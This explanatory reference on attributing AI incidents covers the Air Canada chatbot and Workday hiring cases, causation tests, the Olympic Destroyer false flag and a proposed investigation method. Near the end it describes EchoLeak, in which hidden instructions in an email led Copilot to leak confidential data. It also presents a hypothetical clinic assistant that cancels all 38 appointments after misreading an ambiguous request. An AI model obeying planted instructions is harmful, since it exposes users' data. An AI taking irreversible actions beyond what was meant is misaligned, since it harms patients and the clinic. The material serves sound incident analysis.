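# Attributing AI incidents among model developers, deployers and users

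## What it means to attribute an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm or nearly did. Several parties may have contributed: the company that trained the model, the organisation that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions, and sometimes an attacker. Attribution is a reasoned statement of which party's act or omission contributed, together with the evidence for it and the confidence that evidence supports. Cyberattack investigators, who have the most practice at this work, try to name the group behind an intrusion and say how sure they are. In AI incidents, the parties' identities are often known from the start, and the dispute is over what each party contributed.

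### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site wrongly told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund within a week of booking the first, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides did not settle.

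In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, most of it damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all information on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

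The dispute involves questions of cause, fault and legal liability, which Rivers settled to very different degrees.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt relied on the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied, so the wrong answer was a cause of the loss. The record doesn't show what caused the wrong answer, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. An employee may have written the sentence in advance, the software may have drawn on an outdated policy document, or a language model may have made up the rule. An outside supplier may also have been involved. Which party caused the error depends on which of these happened.

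On fault, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The finding concerns only the airline. Rivers explained it briefly, noting that Air Canada had not said why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation. To establish this, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. None of these elements depends on who made the software. Air Canada therefore had to pay whatever the technical source of the error, although its liability still required negligence. If a supplier caused the error, Air Canada would have to recover the money from that supplier in a separate dispute.

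Courts can also settle a question when evidence is missing, in ways that an investigator of causes cannot. Rivers needed to know what the bereavement fare would have been. Air Canada was best placed to prove it but offered no evidence, so Rivers drew an adverse inference (an assumption that the missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to produce it) and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. This is a fair way to decide who pays, but it would be a poor way to find out why a chatbot gave a wrong answer, because a company may keep quiet about its software for many reasons.

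The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* carries little weight as precedent. Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a post to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. It is useful here as a clear example of liability without a full causal account.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers at the University of York, adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It distinguishes causal responsibility (being a cause of something), role-responsibility (having tasks or duties that come with a position), legal liability, and moral responsibility. Fault in the sense above is a failure in a duty of one's role. According to the paper, a party must normally have been a cause of harm before it can be liable or blameworthy,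 though cases where the law makes an employer answer for an employee complicate this. A party can also cause harm without being liable or blameworthy for it. The paper therefore objects to NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. It argues that investigators need to talk about causes to understand how an injury came about.

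### Developer, deployer and user

The *model developer* is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority, including a company that builds its product on another company's model. The *user* is the person who instructs the system or relies on its output. An *attacker* is a user or outsider who intends harm. One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. In the Canadian case, Air Canada was the deployer and Moffatt was the user. The developer, if there was a separate one, remains unknown.

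Definitions of "deployer" differ. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, deployers also include users and attackers. Someone who uses a free app to clone a neighbour's voice for a prank call is therefore a deployer in the database but not under the Act. Because the database includes such individuals, its count of deployers is not a count of companies.

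The Act's main counterpart to the deployer is the *provider*, which develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is not always the model developer, since a firm that trained nothing can be the provider of a product built on another firm's model.

A deployer can also turn into a provider. Article 25 of the Act names three ways for this to happen, all concerning high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring:

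- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes so.

A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would be turning it into a high-risk system. The bank would then take on the provider's duties for that system, and the original provider would no longer have them. The original provider would still have to cooperate and share necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

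Under the trademark rule, changing the logo on a product can move a set of legal duties from one company to another, even though it doesn't change how the product works or who contributed to its errors. An investigator who infers causal roles from legal titles will therefore sometimes attribute an incident to the wrong party.

### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

American courts are working out a related question, whether a software supplier is responsible when its customers make the final decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used hiring software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

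Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, but in July 2024 the federal court in Northern California accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's *agent* when the employer delegates traditional hiring functions to the vendor's software. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court relied on the allegation that the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote and took part in the decision by recommending some candidates over others.

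Judge Rita Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that California's anti-discrimination law makes a vendor directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under that law must depend on its customers' liability. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

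*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employment lawyers and the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law still hold employers responsible for bias in the tools they buy. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by arguing that they relied on automated hiring technology. A single rejection letter could in principle make both the employer and the tool's vendor liable, each for its own part.

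The case is still far from a finding that the tools discriminated. Lin provisionally certified a collective action on the age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to dissolve it and to refuse a wider class action. The hearing date is 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In those filings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It adds that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself.

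This is a defendant's argument, and Lin had already rejected a version of it. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that when she certified the collective, she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as one unified policy, even if its effects varied from employer to employer. That was enough to let people join the suit, but it does not establish what happened to any one application, and the public evidence on that is thin. HR Dive reports that Mobley inferred that software had rejected him because the refusals often came immediately or in the middle of the night. The plaintiffs might learn much more about the tools from the results of Workday's own bias tests, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that they could not have the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*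 explains that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

### But-for causes and where they fail

The usual legal test of causation is counterfactual. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the harm would probably not have happened. The chatbot's answer was clearly a but-for cause, because with correct information Moffatt would not have bought those tickets on those terms.

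The but-for test is harder to apply to a single job applicant. If 300 people apply for one post and a biased tool gives the older ones lower scores, nearly all of the older applicants would have missed the job even with a fair tool. For most of them, the bias was not a but-for cause of rejection, but it was a *contributing factor*, meaning that it made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not it was necessary. Over thousands of applications, the effect of such a factor can be clear in the statistics but uncertain in every individual case. The disparate impact doctrine in American discrimination law is suited to this situation because it allows applicants to challenge a selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent.

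Attribution is also difficult when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a bakery takes orders through an AI assistant that blocks a sale only if the model detects that the customer has a nut allergy and the bakery's ingredient list says the cake contains nuts. A customer mentions a nut allergy, but the model fails to detect it because of a defect in its training. The bakery has also left the nuts off its list. The sale goes through and the customer falls ill.

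Correcting only the model's defect or only the list would not have stopped the sale of the cake, because the other mistake would still have let it through. Neither fault passes the but-for test, so by that test neither the developer nor the bakery caused the sale, which cannot be right. If the bakery had designed the assistant to block a sale on *either* signal, correcting either mistake would have stopped the sale, so both would have been but-for causes. The result depends on how the safeguards combine, and an investigator has to know that before running the test.

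Porter and colleagues use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which can handle redundant causes. It defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. One sufficient set for the illness consists of the two-condition rule, the cake with nuts, the allergic customer who eats it, and the model's failure to notice the allergy. This set is sufficient whether or not the ingredient list is correct. Without the model's failure, the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the harm, so the failure is a cause. Another sufficient set contains the faulty list in place of the model's failure, so the bakery's omission is also a cause.

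The set may contain only things that really happened. Suppose the assistant had never consulted the ingredient list and had told the customer, from general knowledge of recipes, that the cake was safe. The faulty list could still have caused another accident later, but it would have played no part in this one. Only a log of what the assistant looked up would show which of the two situations had occurred.

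Many factors pass the NESS test, including the customer's decision to order a cake. The York group accept this and treat the test as a threshold, which a party meets by being *a* cause, even if not the sole or most important one. The test does not rank the parties, let alone assign each a percentage. Narrowing a long list of causes to the acts and omissions worth reporting requires considering what each party was supposed to do.

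### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Two well-known arguments cast doubt on whether this can work for AI at all. The argument from *many hands* is that so many people influence a system's behaviour that tracing an outcome to any one of them becomes very hard. A single rejection through Workday's software may involve engineers at two companies, the employer that configured the features, a recruiter who read a ranking, and perhaps the managers whose past hiring decisions ended up in the training data. Each contribution may be small and poorly documented.

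The *responsibility gap* would remain even if every contribution were on record. The argument, roughly, starts from the premise that moral responsibility requires control over what one does and the ability to foresee its consequences. An autonomous system can harm someone without any human acting at that moment, and it makes no sense to blame the system because it is not a moral agent. The people who built and deployed it could not foresee or control this particular output, so they are excused too, and nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

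Putting a human in the loop so that somebody is always answerable may simply move the problem onto that person. Porter and colleagues describe the *liability sink*, an operator or clinician who absorbs the legal consequences of a whole system's failure, often because that person is the easiest to sue. The corresponding term for moral blame is the *moral crumple zone*. One of their examples is a person expected to take back control of an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. This is not feasible, so failing to do it is a bad basis for blame.

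Some philosophers argue that there is no gap because senior people, such as military commanders, have enough control. Others would hold the machines themselves responsible in a weaker sense and "sanction" them by retraining. A more moderate view limits the gap to rare cases of unforeseen behaviour and traces responsibility back to the people who chose to take the risk of deploying the system. This view seems the most convincing, but it makes those people responsible for accepting a risk rather than for a particular output. It also does not settle who caused the output, since engineers who could not have foreseen it may still have caused it. Even if no one is to blame, compensation may still be available, because under strict product liability a manufacturer can owe damages without having been careless.

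The York group replaces the question "who is responsible for the accident?" with a series of statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", each specifying the sense of responsibility and the exact occurrence. For example, a clinician may be responsible for acting on an AI system's reading of a scan, but not for the threshold at which its makers trained it to flag a scan as high-risk. Under this method, someone can be blamed for neglecting a duty only if the duty is clear, suited to its context, feasible, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Porter and colleagues apply the method to an imagined collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed vessel, in which salt had degraded the ship's sensors. Several actors' omissions count as causes under NESS, so the analysis does not identify a single culprit.

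A companion paper, *What's my role?* (Ryan Conmy, Habli, Al-Qaddoumi and two co-authors, 2023), builds such maps role by role, listing the tasks and resources that belong to each. It applies them to the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, and to a planned system for predicting complications of diabetes.

A role map is a persuasive reply to the many-hands argument because it turns one unanswerable question into many that somebody could answer. It does less to address the responsibility gap, since even a complete map might contain an output that no one could have foreseen. It also depends on information that outsiders seldom have. A role map of the Air Canada case would need to include whoever had the task of keeping the chatbot's answers consistent with the fare rules. The tribunal's record does not show whether that was an employee or a supplier, or whether anyone had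 the task at all.

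## How cyber attribution works: the Olympic Destroyer attack

Investigators of cyberattacks also work from incomplete records, with the added difficulty that the attacker may have forged some of the evidence. The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, is a well-documented example. Within a month, researchers had found traces pointing to North Korea, China and Russia, and had shown that the most convincing one was fake. American prosecutors did not name suspects until more than two and a half years after the attack.

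### The attack and its first suspects

On the evening of 9 February 2018, around the time of the opening ceremony, computers belonging to the Olympic organisers and their IT contractor began to reboot and fail. Wi-Fi and display screens went down, and visitors could not print tickets because the Olympic website was offline. The organisers recovered within about 12 hours, according to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. Two days later, the organisers confirmed a cyberattack but did not speculate about who was responsible.

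The cause was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer. On each computer it collected passwords and built a new copy of itself, which used all the passwords gathered so far to log in to neighbouring machines. A component called the wiper destroyed files on shared drives, deleted backups and left computers unable to restart. Analysts could work out where a copy had been from the passwords it carried. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, compared copies from several networks and traced the worm to at least three starting points: the contractor, a group of ski resort hotels and a server of the organisers.

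Accusations began within three days. The Israeli company Intezer Labs linked the attack to Chinese hacking groups. Press articles suggested that the Russian group Fancy Bear was responsible, based partly on earlier observations by the security company CrowdStrike, although a CrowdStrike vice-president said that no evidence connected Fancy Bear to the attack. Microsoft reported that the worm used EternalRomance, a known method of breaking into Windows computers, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. The *Washington Post* then cited two anonymous American officials who blamed Russian military spies.

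Later that month Cisco Talos explained why each clue was weak. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, APT3, but that tool derived from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. The worm also looked for a file whose name resembled those used in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which researchers link to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Its wiper overwrote only the beginning of large files, as a Lazarus wiper did. Published reports had described both features, so an imitator could have copied them. One clue was stronger because, according to Intezer, only the Chinese group APT10 had ever used a particular function for generating encryption keys. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not allow "unambiguous attribution". Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*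 likewise describes small overlaps with so many unrelated groups that they did not help identify the author.

### The forged fingerprint

The strongest clue was in the Rich header, a part of the file that few analysts examined. Microsoft's standard tools insert this block of data when a programmer builds a Windows program, and it lists the tools used and the number of items each one produced. On 13 February Kaspersky found that the header in the Olympic Destroyer wiper was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. The header matched no other file, clean or malicious, in Kaspersky's collection.

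Some of the analysts were suspicious because North Korea had no obvious reason to attack Games that Kim Jong-un's sister attended. Lazarus also protected its programs with passwords of at least 30 characters and never stored the passwords in the programs, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained the password "123". The analysts therefore checked whether the header matched the program it was supposed to describe.

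The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the Bluenoroff header into the wiper as a *false flag*, evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work.

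A second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, had a genuine header and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had rebuilt it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. The file's internal timestamp was 10:42 UTC, or 7:42 p.m. in Korea. Timestamps can be faked too, but American prosecutors later said the attackers released the wiper on the contractor's network at about 7:42 p.m.

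The proof of forgery is unusually good because anyone with the file can repeat the comparison. It removes the main evidence against Lazarus but does not quite clear the group, which could in theory have planted a detectable fake of its own work. Kaspersky found this implausible because the plan would have depended on guessing how clever the investigators would be. The proof also did not identify the forger. The attackers had rented servers and private connections from services that Fancy Bear had used before, but they might have done so to frame Fancy Bear. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that "attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

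### The indictment

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) summarises the charges, which also cover blackouts in Ukraine and NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread around the world in 2017. Prosecutors allege that the officers attacked the Games after the International Olympic Committee banned Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping.

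The US Department of Justice's indictment contains details that malware analysis could not have supplied. Prosecutors allege that the attackers began preparing on 4 December 2017, the day before the committee suspended Russia, and that in January they extracted passwords from more than 16,000 of the contractor's computers and servers. Prosecutors also allege that the attackers studied samples of Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to imitate it, and that shortly after releasing the wiper they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage.

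If the charges are true, some of the weak early clues were right. Talos noted similarities to NotPetya in its first report, and prosecutors say two officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, wrote parts of both programs. Analysts were still right to give the resemblance little weight, because the shared techniques were public by then. The articles about Fancy Bear seem to have named the correct intelligence service but the wrong unit.

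The charges remain accusations, and the law presumes the officers innocent. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* describes the US practice, begun in 2014, of using criminal charges to blame foreign states for hacking. Ten such indictments appeared in 2018 alone. Indictments offer more detail than a press statement, but unless a defendant comes to court, nobody cross-examines the witnesses or tests the evidence.

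### The Q model

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty and that attacks are not simply attributable or unattributable. Their model of the process, called the Q model after the questions investigators must ask, has three levels, followed by communication of the result.

At the *tactical* level, investigators ask how the attack worked. They study the point of entry, the code, the servers, and the attackers' working hours, language and mistakes. In the Olympic case, this includes studying how the worm spread and comparing the headers.

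At the *operational* level, analysts ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. They combine technical findings with other information and develop competing hypotheses. At one resort, for example, the worm started from the server that ran the ski lifts and gates, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had chosen that server deliberately. Any theory of the attack also has to explain why the attackers destroyed far less than their access allowed.

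At the *strategic* level, the questions are who was responsible, why they did it, and how the victim should respond. Rid and Buchanan expect more uncertainty at higher levels, because the answers are further from the physical traces and depend more on assumptions. Olympic Destroyer fit this pattern, because by March 2018 Kaspersky could describe the wiper almost line by line but could only guess at the motive. Its guesses included a show of strength in secret negotiations and an experiment in fooling researchers, but not revenge for the doping ban.

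Analysts can also use evidence from one level to correct conclusions at another. Doubts about North Korea's motive, a strategic matter, led the analysts to re-examine the header. But reasoning from motive can mislead just as easily. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation report (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), describes the 2015 attack that took the French network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours. The hackers posted Islamic State propaganda on the station's social media accounts, and observers believed Islamic State was responsible partly because a Western broadcaster was the sort of target it would choose. Investigators later traced the attack to the Russian group APT28, also known as Fancy Bear.

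Rid and Buchanan count communication as part of attribution because officials and the public see only a small fraction of the work. Agencies usually prefer secrecy to protect their sources, but Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders improve it and helps other potential victims defend themselves.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sorts the evidence into five kinds: tradecraft, infrastructure, malware, intent and indicators from external sources.

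*Tradecraft* means an attacker's habitual behaviour. The guide ranks it as the most important kind because habits are harder to change than tools. It loses value once a report describes the habits, because others can then copy them. The imitators did not reproduce one such habit, Lazarus's use of long passwords. *Infrastructure* is the servers and networks an attacker uses, which may be rented, shared or stolen. *Malware* is hostile software, and the Olympic case shows how far an attacker can falsify it. *Intent* is what the attacker was committed to doing, judged from the political context. *External sources* include security companies, journalists and academics.

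Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and informants. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the *aperture*, and they think a wide aperture matters most at the upper levels. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators even checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

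The press release on the Olympic Destroyer indictment gives some idea of how many sources can contribute to an attribution. The US Department of Justice thanked Britain's intelligence services, the governments of South Korea and several other countries, and companies including Google, Facebook and Cisco. The Department did not explain what each had supplied.

### Probability and confidence

An investigator has to express uncertainty in words that readers will understand in the same way. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties a fixed vocabulary to ranges of probability:

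| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Probability* here is how likely a conclusion is to be true. A *confidence level* (low, moderate or high) describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the conclusion are. The directive forbids analysts from combining the two in one sentence because readers would confuse them.

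An analyst who had just seen the matching headers on 13 February 2018 might reasonably have thought it very likely that Lazarus was responsible. Her confidence should still have been low, because the judgement relied on one feature of one file, and nobody had yet checked whether that feature was authentic. A reader told only "very likely" would not have known that a single further test could overturn the conclusion, as it soon did. An analyst can also have high confidence, after a thorough investigation, that two suspects are about equally likely to be responsible.

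Readers also need to know which conclusion a confidence level applies to. In its first account of Olympic Destroyer, Cisco Talos reported "moderate confidence" that it had found the program used in the attack. A hurried reader could have thought this referred to who was responsible.

American practice does not fully separate the two scales. The 2018 guide defines high confidence as evidence beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative, and low confidence as more than half of the evidence pointing one way, with significant gaps remaining. These definitions describe the quality of a case but also imply how likely it is to be true, so an analyst who follows them will rarely report high confidence that a claim has an even chance of being true.

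### Grading the sources

Confidence in a conclusion depends on the evidence behind it, and many intelligence and police services grade each piece of evidence with the *Admiralty system*. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability cannot be judged. A number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. A usually reliable informant with an implausible story might receive B5, while an unknown caller whose tip is confirmed by three other sources could receive F1.

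Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses this system in the attribution framework it published in 2025. Its analysts grade the evidence and first group related incidents into a cluster. As evidence accumulates, they can reclassify the cluster as a temporary group and finally as a named actor. This lets a company report that several attacks are related before it knows who carried them out.

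A cautious analyst would have graded the *Washington Post* story about Russian spies near the bottom, because outsiders could not assess the two anonymous officials it cited and the article offered nothing to check. Kaspersky dismissed such articles as rumour. The later indictment matched the story, but the low grade was not a mistake, since a grade reflects what a reader could have known at the time.

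Forged evidence is harder to grade. The wiper came from a victim's network, which was a reliable source, and the laboratory read its header correctly. But the attacker wrote the header and had good reason to lie. Grading it by the laboratory's reputation would have rated a planted clue as highly reliable. An analyst has to ask who could have written or altered a record, as well as who handed it over.

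### One attributor or many

Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 notable incidents from 1986 to 2017 and found no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. Cybersecurity companies publish quickly because a prominent report attracts customers. They also use different names for the same hacking groups. Governments often make accusations without showing their evidence, and sometimes they make none. The United States never formally accused China of the 2015 theft of 21.5 million personnel records, although many people believed China was responsible.

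The RAND team proposed an independent Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 technical and policy experts from companies, universities and research organisations. Victims would ask it to investigate, and it would choose which cases to take. Members would analyse the evidence separately, then try to reach a consensus, and would publish majority and minority opinions if they failed. Each finding would include a confidence level and enough technical detail for others to examine it. The consortium would not take part in punishing anyone.

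States could volunteer information but could not be members. Davis and colleagues reasoned that governments would rely on secrets they could not publish, shape findings to suit their interests and steer the group away from their own operations. By contrast, Microsoft, which paid for the RAND study, proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) sees merit in a central attribution body but wants governments, companies and researchers to keep attributing attacks alongside it. They can then confirm or challenge one another's findings, and attribution does not depend on a single institution that could fail or be captured. She also argues that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another to release enough evidence for others to cross-check.

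The Olympic case supports her view that rivals are valuable. Competition produced some hasty accusations, but other companies exposed the weaknesses in those accusations within weeks. Kaspersky, which disproved the North Korean trail, is a Russian firm, and Davis and colleagues mention earlier accusations that it ignored suspected Russian attacks. Readers did not have to trust Kaspersky's finding because they could examine the file themselves. A consortium might have reached the same result with fewer false starts, but it probably would not have traced the attack to the GRU without help from intelligence agencies, a limit the RAND team concede for some cases.

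### A machine, a person and a responsible party

Some disagreements about attribution arise because people are answering different questions. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates attribution to a machine, to the person who started the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible.

He imagines an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. It comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, controls her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss, Sergey, recently had dinner with his friend Ivan, a senior Russian intelligence officer. Ivan complained about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco but did not mention hacking.

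Finding the *machine* requires technical traces and access to other people's records. Investigators would start from the internet address of Karen's computer, ask her provider who was using that address, and search the computer for a link to the next one. The provider may have deleted its logs, or many customers may share one address. If the computer is abroad, investigators may need a foreign government's help. In the Olympic case, Kaspersky followed a connection from an infected hotel server to a machine in Argentina. A Bulgarian reseller revealed that the buyer had used an address in Norway, but that address belonged to a service that hides its customers' locations. Another lead ended at a small network in Kazakhstan.

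To identify the *person*, investigators need evidence from outside the machines. George's computer may have launched the attack while someone else was using his password, just as someone other than the owner may be driving a car when it hits a pedestrian. Past behaviour, informants or messages on a private forum might suggest that George was at the keyboard. Rid and Buchanan describe how a CrowdStrike researcher used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online album, in a folder named "office", then led the researcher to a Shanghai building that housed a Chinese military unit. Some security companies distrust such research into individuals.

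Attribution to a *responsible party* involves legal and political judgement as well as factual uncertainty. If the six men in the Olympic indictment are GRU officers who acted as prosecutors allege, little further judgement is needed to hold the Russian state responsible. In other cases a government may only have encouraged an attack, or known of it and ignored it, and Davis and colleagues point out that there is no settled way to word such a finding. Investigators could establish every fact in Lin's story, including the conversation at dinner, and still disagree about whether Ivan's complaint makes Russia responsible. The proof required also depends on what it is for. Eichensehr notes that under the American law on economic espionage, prosecutors must identify the thief and also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

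## An attribution method for AI incidents

An AI incident usually involves several known parties rather than one hidden culprit, so investigators have to adapt the methods of cyber attribution. The method below is this reference's own proposal, and no court or agency has adopted it. It draws on published work on cyber attribution, AI agent failures and the mathematics of responsibility.

### What carries over from cyber attribution

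Investigators of AI incidents can use the methods that worked for the Olympic Destroyer analysts. They should test competing hypotheses, ask who could have written or altered a record, and distinguish the probability of a conclusion from their confidence in the evidence.

Lin's three kinds of attribution lead to a single culprit, from a machine to a person and then to the party behind that person. After an AI incident, investigators have to consider several parties, because the developer, the deployer and the user may each have made the harm more likely in a different way. An attacker's habits and rented servers are relevant only if there was an attacker, in which case investigators need both methods, one to find the attacker and the other to explain why the system let the attack succeed.

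AI investigators can often re-create an incident, a great advantage over those investigating human attackers such as GRU officers. Their disadvantage is that the company under suspicion often holds the evidence. Anyone with a copy of the Olympic Destroyer wiper could check its forged header, but normally only the companies that run a model have its logs.

In a hypothetical case, a physiotherapy clinic sets up an assistant, based on a developer's language model, to manage its appointments. On Monday the receptionist types "clear Tuesday's cancellations", wanting the assistant to delete the entries of patients who have already cancelled. Instead, the assistant cancels all 38 of Tuesday's appointments and texts the patients. The developer's newest model tends to act on ambiguous requests without asking what they mean. The clinic's manager had also let the assistant cancel appointments in bulk,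 which its job never required.

### Candidate causes and the records that reveal them

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a diary. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for finding out why agents cause harm. They borrow from aviation and other fields in which investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. The framework sorts possible causes into three groups:

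- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and the scaffolding (program code that connects the model to users and tools).
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, such as the wording of the task, the agent's tools and the information that reached it.
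- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. In the clinic, the assistant's misreading of "clear" was an error of understanding. The developer's training, the receptionist's wording and the assistant's access to a tool it did not need all contributed to that error. An investigator who wrote only that "the AI misunderstood" would have missed how each party contributed.

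The three groups do not correspond to developer, deployer and user. Either a developer or a deployer may write a system prompt, and either a deployer or a user may give an agent too many tools. The investigator therefore also has to record who controlled each factor.

Ezell and colleagues also match these factors to the records that could reveal them. Tool information, such as versions and access rights, helps identify only contextual factors. Documentation and change logs help identify system factors. Cognitive errors are the hardest to establish because the relevant records are the model's responses and actions, its reasoning traces (the text it writes while working through a task), and their timestamps and identifiers. Without those records, an investigator would need the same model version and settings to reconstruct the incident.

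Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot, which had access to the inbox, would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe the flaw but omit the logs and reasoning traces, so outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

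Logs may not survive for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Other evidence never reaches the developer. For example, the user may be the only one who knows which accounts an agent could use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers may hold signs of an incident, and that no single party can see them all.

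### Six classes of evidence

The method sorts evidence into six classes: system records, re-run tests, design documents and permissions, comparison with other models or deployments, statements by the parties and by the model, and findings made under legal powers.

*System records* are the logs, change histories and sensor data from the time of the incident. They predate the dispute, so nobody wrote them to win it. But whoever holds them may release only some of them. A log can also accurately record false content, such as an attacker's hidden instructions.

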